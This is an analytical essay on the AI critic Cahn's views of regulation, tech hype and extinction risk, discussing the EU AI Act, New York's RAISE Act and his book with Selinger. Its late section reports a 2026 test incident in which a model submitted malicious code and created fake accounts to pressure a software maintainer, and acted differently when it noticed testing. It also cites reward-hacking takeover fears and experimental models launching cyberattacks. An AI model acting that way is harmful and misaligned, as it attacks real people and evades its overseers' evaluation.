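### Company promises and dangers before release

In July 2023, three months before Biden's order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. Their promises included testing the security of their systems before release, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Cahn appears to have said nothing in public about the commitments, and he has written little about self-regulation, so his view has to be inferred from remarks on other matters. In 2021 he welcomed companies that audited their hiring tools voluntarily, and in 2024 he and Schneier expected market pressure to weaken OpenAI's assurances about personal data. Apparently he doesn't mind companies making promises, so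 long as legislators don't treat them as a substitute for law.

Events in 2026 gave Cahn a better example than any he had used. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how badly designed experiments at AI companies that summer led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The experiments were tests of unreleased models, and in 2023 the industry had offered testing before release as a safeguard.

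These incidents are at least as awkward for Cahn, because a ban on facial recognition or hiring software forbids customers from using a product, and these cases involved no customer or product. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee how scientific protocols for AI research are made, which is closer to regulating laboratories than to anything S.T.O.P. proposed in these years. Neither Cahn nor S.T.O.P. seems to have addressed this point. Their other remedy, liability, still applies, since a company whose servers an experimental model has attacked can sue the developer even if the model hasn't been released. The company would face the same difficulty in finding out what the model did and why.

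Lawmakers have now enacted both approaches. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans specific uses of AI. As adopted, it forbids AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predictions of crime based solely on profiling. It also forbids building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, inferring traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data, and reading emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

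The prohibition closest to Cahn's concerns has the largest gaps. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes. The article does not ban them from searching recorded footage for a face. Most hiring software also remains legal under separate conditions. These rules fall well short of the "complete ban" Cahn demanded in 2023.

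New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates the developers of the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use them. Under the amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the Legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that clause, the only part of the bill that resembled a ban. The Act's future depends on the federal government. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argued in November that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

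Cahn does not appear to have taken a public position on either law. Article 5 imposes bans, the form of regulation he prefers, though he might object to its exceptions. The RAISE Act deals with catastrophes, and he has argued that talk of extinction diverts lawmakers from present harms. The act also leaves each developer to write its own safety plan, so it is a form of self-regulation backed by fines. His 2023 complaint about audits that companies can game would apply to these plans too, but the state can punish a developer for breaking its plan, a power the White House lacked over the promises companies made in 2023.

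## Hype and talk of extinction, 2023 to 2026

Cahn has criticized hiring software, facial recognition and chatbots. His fullest explanation of why people keep buying such technology despite critics' warnings is in *Move Slow and Upgrade* (Selinger and Cahn, 2026), which he wrote with Selinger, who teaches at the Rochester Institute of Technology. They argue that Americans invest far too much in sudden, disruptive technology and too little in gradual improvement. The book came out in February 2026, but they were writing the introduction as Donald Trump prepared to begin his second term. Only one of the ten chapters is mainly about generative AI.

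### Lottery tickets and bank deposits

Selinger and Cahn use "innovation" as shorthand for sudden change that breaks with the status quo, and "upgrade" for gradual change. Cleaning up a lake through decades of environmental rules is an upgrade, while adding an invasive species to clean it is an innovation. They compare buying an innovation to spending a dollar on a lottery ticket, and buying an upgrade to putting the dollar in the bank. People who buy innovations look at the best case, while people who buy upgrades look at the median case.

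On this account, sellers start with a technology and then look for a problem. A few years before ChatGPT, hardly anyone would have said that writing took too long, yet companies now present faster writing as the way to a better world. Meta spent billions on the metaverse, a virtual world for work and socializing, without first asking why the public would want one. Cahn puts much of the blame on venture capital. At the book's launch in New York on March 4, recorded in the Engelberg Center's *Book Event* (2026), he said that investors who expect twenty times their money within two years cannot fund the tinkerers who make most improvements.

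An audience member asked Cahn how to tell the two kinds of change apart. He suggested checking whether the promised benefit is out of proportion to the cost, and whether the product extends a proven practice or abandons it. When another questioner summed up his position as a call for better cost-benefit analysis, Cahn agreed and added, "look at the median outcome".

That last piece of advice differs from good cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a city can spend $10 million on a program certain to prevent 1,000 infections, or on one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 50,000 and otherwise none. The median outcome of the second program is zero, so an upgrader would choose the first. On average, though, the second prevents 5,000. A city that can make only one such bet has a reason to choose the first program, but a country that makes hundreds would do better with the second. The comparison to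 lottery tickets assumes that innovations, like real tickets, lose money on average.

Justin Hendrix, who wrote the book's foreword, interviewed Selinger and Cahn for the podcast episode *In Age of Disruption, a Defense of Incrementalism* (2026). Selinger insisted that the book was not a "screed against disruptive moonshots" and argued only that people overvalue them. But case studies chosen largely for their failures cannot show that people overvalue moonshots, because that depends on the results of all such bets, including the successful ones.

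### Exposure apps, contact tracers and vaccines

At the launch, Cahn spent the most time on an example from the book's Covid chapter. In 2020 Apple and Google built exposure notification into their phones. Phones near each other exchanged short-range radio signals, and when a user tested positive, the system could alert people whose phones had recently been close by. The alerts were very valuable because tests were scarce. Cahn recalled ordering a test at about the time Governor Andrew Cuomo published his book on Covid leadership, and receiving the book a week before the test.

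"But it doesn't work," he said. Two people six feet apart may have a brick wall between them, or be wearing masks, or sharing a hookah pipe. A trained investigator asks about such details, which a phone cannot detect. He preferred Massachusetts's approach of paying people to contact the infected and work out which friends, relatives and neighbors they might have exposed.

Shira Ovide, the Washington Post reporter interviewing him, objected that human tracers are expensive and flawed too. Cahn replied that with an upgrade, what you get is "written on the box", so a government that spends $10 million can estimate the benefits and harms beforehand. He gave no such estimate for Massachusetts. His claim that New York State had spent more than $20 million on the alternative is doubtful. He contrasted Massachusetts with states that went to IBM, but IBM built New York's digital vaccine passport,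 not its exposure app, so he may have confused the two programs.

His verdict on the apps is also too sweeping. Wymant and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2021, found that about 6 percent of the people alerted by the app in England and Wales went on to test positive, close to the rate among contacts found by human tracers. They estimated that the app prevented several hundred thousand cases in roughly its first three months. More than a quarter of the population used it. Uptake was much lower in many American states, so Cahn may well be right about New York, but the brick walls did not make the method useless. Massachusetts itself adopted an exposure app in 2021.

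Ovide countered that the mRNA vaccines were a moonshot that had been hugely successful. Cahn answered that researchers had been improving the vaccine platform for decades, and that the real novelty in the pandemic was governments' willingness to pay for rapid deployment of vaccines that regulators had not yet approved. He called this "a classic upgrade", since everyone knew both the potential benefit and the risk that the money would buy nothing.

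This stretches the word "upgrade" a long way. A large payment that may return nothing sounds like a lottery ticket. Cahn had told Hendrix that the vaccine funding was "a bit of a moonshot idea", and the book's introduction offers novel vaccines as evidence that innovation sometimes does good. If a bet becomes an upgrade once it has paid off, no success can count against the theory. The same reasoning would also make language models an upgrade, because they too came out of decades of gradual research. Cahn pointed out at the same event that machine learning and the linear algebra beneath it are old. He needs some reason other than their history for treating vaccines and chatbots differently.

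### The argument applied to AI

His reason is that vaccine researchers knew what problem they were trying to solve. Companies "basically spent all this money developing these LLMs", he told Hendrix, and only then asked what the models were good for. Nobody had set out to spend billions on realistic fake pornography, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced it.

Building a technology first and finding uses for it later makes unexpected harm more likely, because nobody tests for uses that nobody has imagined. It is weaker evidence about whether the technology will turn out to be valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic did not build chatbots to settle conjectures in computer science, but that doesn't make a chatbot's proof any less valuable.

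Cahn also said that government agencies were adopting AI at unprecedented speed and repeating old failures faster and on a larger scale. Hendrix had just mentioned the inventories of AI systems that federal agencies publish, but Cahn did not cite a system from them. He was more specific at the launch, where he named Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers were using as they pulled people from cars and homes in Minneapolis. He argued that no algorithm developed in Beijing could do comparable damage, because the threat comes from combining software with the force of law. He had made the same argument about spreadsheets in 2019, and it has held up better than his remarks on what the software can do.

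His evidence that businesses were losing interest was anecdotal. Senior product managers at large technology companies had told him that they pitched expensive models to clients and could not find a profitable use. Where a model could replace manual labor, it cost more to run than paying people the minimum wage. He did not name the companies or give any prices. He thought the fear of missing out on AI was starting to fade, and he was already urging people to prepare for "the next hype cycle".

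He makes exceptions. At the launch he praised machine learning for protein folding and personalized medicine, which he regards as extensions of existing work with large datasets. He also accepted that a language model could turn an overworked doctor's curt message into a considerate reply, with the doctor still supplying the medical content.

Selinger went further than Cahn on chatbots. "I don't think LLMs should be giving any advice at all," he told Hendrix, because they don't know what they don't know. If a tenured professor asked about the job market, a chatbot would list options without asking whether he wanted to give up a secure post. Selinger wanted companies to limit the models to brainstorming and finding information. Cahn agreed that the models illustrated the book's argument, but he then discussed how companies had developed them and did not respond to the proposal. It would be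 hard to enforce, because a list of a patient's treatment options and their risks is information that most patients would also take as advice.

### What Cahn has said about superintelligence

Few of Cahn's known statements concern superintelligence, and even fewer concern extinction. Neither subject appears in the book's chapter titles. The introduction describes the chapter on generative AI, where Selinger and Cahn argue that the technology "hasn't come close to being artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, and that current systems match patterns without understanding. They were judging the systems they knew when they wrote it, not what later ones might do.

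Cahn came closest to a direct answer near the end of the launch. An audience member asked how to dissuade a friend from working for Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. The friend's reason was that America must keep up with China. Ovide said that people in the AI safety movement similarly argue that if they don't build a superpowerful AI, somebody with worse intentions will. Cahn asked listeners to imagine the same argument for building a coal plant in their neighborhood because China might build one. He added that Chinese laboratories were only a few months behind the American ones and released nearly all their models for anyone to copy. He said that if the fear was too much destructive AI in the world, "the response isn't to have more of it".

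The coal plant is a poor analogy for the view he was attacking. People who want a responsible laboratory to build superintelligence first usually hope that the first system could defend against later, more dangerous ones, whereas a coal plant cannot stop anyone from building another. His remark about China is a better reply, because a lead of a few months leaves little time to build such a defense, especially if rivals can copy the result.

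Many people worried about extinction would accept Cahn's reply. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). In his reply, Cahn opposed racing to build dangerous AI. He did not deny that the AI would be dangerous, nor did he say whether he thought superintelligence was possible or extinction likely.

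The book's principles don't settle the matter for him either. Someone who plans for the median case will ignore a 5 percent chance of either a catastrophe or a miracle. But Cahn's favorite upgraders are cybersecurity workers, and he praised them to Hendrix for "assuming the worst will happen" and building in ways to contain it. Someone who applied that habit to superintelligence would take precautions even if they thought disaster improbable.

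### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

On May 30, 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi, they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Critics soon replied that such talk distracts from harm already happening. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat is wrongful arrests, wider surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

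Cahn does not make this argument in the book's introduction or in either of the March conversations. His priorities are much the same, but attributing the argument to him is at most an inference. The argument also combines several claims that need different evidence.

The claim about public concern is the best tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, which they published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which suggests that one concern does not displace the other. Present harms worried participants much more in every case. But the experiments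 measured reactions to only a few headlines, so they cannot show how years of coverage affect the choices of editors or legislators.

Distraction is more plausible in a legislature, because its time is limited. But New York enacted its notice rule for algorithmic pricing and the RAISE Act in 2025, and the European Union's AI Act bans several of the practices that civil rights groups object to. When Cahn attacked Biden's executive order in 2023, five months after the extinction statement, he complained about audits and the lack of a ban on facial recognition. In a review published that December, Erich Grunewald also found that the policies governments had adopted since extinction risk became prominent had not neglected present harms. None of this shows what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

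Grunewald also examined money and attention, using internet searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates and the funding of organizations that work on current harms. He found no sign that any of these had suffered, although he considered none of his evidence conclusive. His data end in 2023, less than a year after extinction began to receive large-scale public attention. The competition for researchers may be tighter. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from July 2025, argues for dealing with present harms first because research resources are limited. This argument is about how to allocate future resources, so it can be right even if concern about extinction has not yet distracted anyone from present harms.

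The last claim concerns companies' motives. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling investors that their work is "maximally important" and needs unprecedented sums. Cahn told Hendrix something similar about people who shout "eureka" but turn out to be making a sales pitch, though he was talking about promised breakthroughs. Seymour's explanation fits a chief executive who is raising capital. It fits Hinton less well, since he signed the statement as an emeritus professor, and it hardly fits Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher whose warning CBS News covered in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). In any case, a seller's motive is a reason to look for other evidence, and some now comes from outside the companies.

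### The case for alarm in late 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". As Forbes Australia reported, the worry is that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to get high scores without helping. Christiano's forecast is one expert's judgment, but researchers can look for the mechanism he fears in existing models.

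A month earlier the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, its report on a test that went wrong in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, though, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

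A skeptic can fairly answer that the testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, which fits well with Cahn's long-standing view that the danger lies in the power people hand to software. The incident was also far from a takeover. But it does not fit the division between present and hypothetical harms that the distraction argument depends on, because the attack took place in 2026 and involved a real maintainer. It is also useful evidence for estimating the chance of a later catastrophe, because the model's stated judgment of right and wrong did not control its actions.

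### A bubble and real capability

Cahn told Hendrix in March that the AI bubble felt "constantly on the brink of bursting". He gave no date or measure, so the prediction is hard to check, but falling share prices that autumn gave it some support. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters found investors worried about how companies would finance their spending on AI and whether it would pay.

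Other critics of the boom had described the financial danger in more detail than Cahn did. Mark Hurst, reviewing the book in Creative Good's *In praise of moving slow*, thought investment in AI had outgrown the dotcom bubble. He quoted the writer Cory Doctorow's fear that seven companies making up 35 percent of the S&P 500 were passing the same $100 billion IOU among themselves. If a company's sales depend on a customer it has financed, trouble at either can spread quickly to the other.

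The technology kept advancing as the shares fell. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came out in late October, days before the November sell-off, and Anthropic published its results on black holes in November. Demand for the hardware had not collapsed either. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported on November 17 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua.

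These facts are compatible because a share price depends on expected profit, and a useful model may not be profitable. A company might spend $100 billion on data centers, expecting to earn $20 billion a year. Its model does everything the company promised, but a rival gives away one that is nearly as good, so the company has to cut its prices and earns $5 billion a year instead. If investors value the business at ten times its annual profit, its value drops from $200 billion to $50 billion, even though the model is as capable as before. Cahn described the conditions for this when he said that Chinese laboratories were a few months behind and were letting anyone copy their work.

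The fall in shares therefore supports his suspicion that investors were paying too much, but not his other claim at the launch, that the leading models were "not particularly good at actually solving the problems most people have". Testing that claim would require data on what people use the models for and how often the models get it right, which a stock index does not measure.
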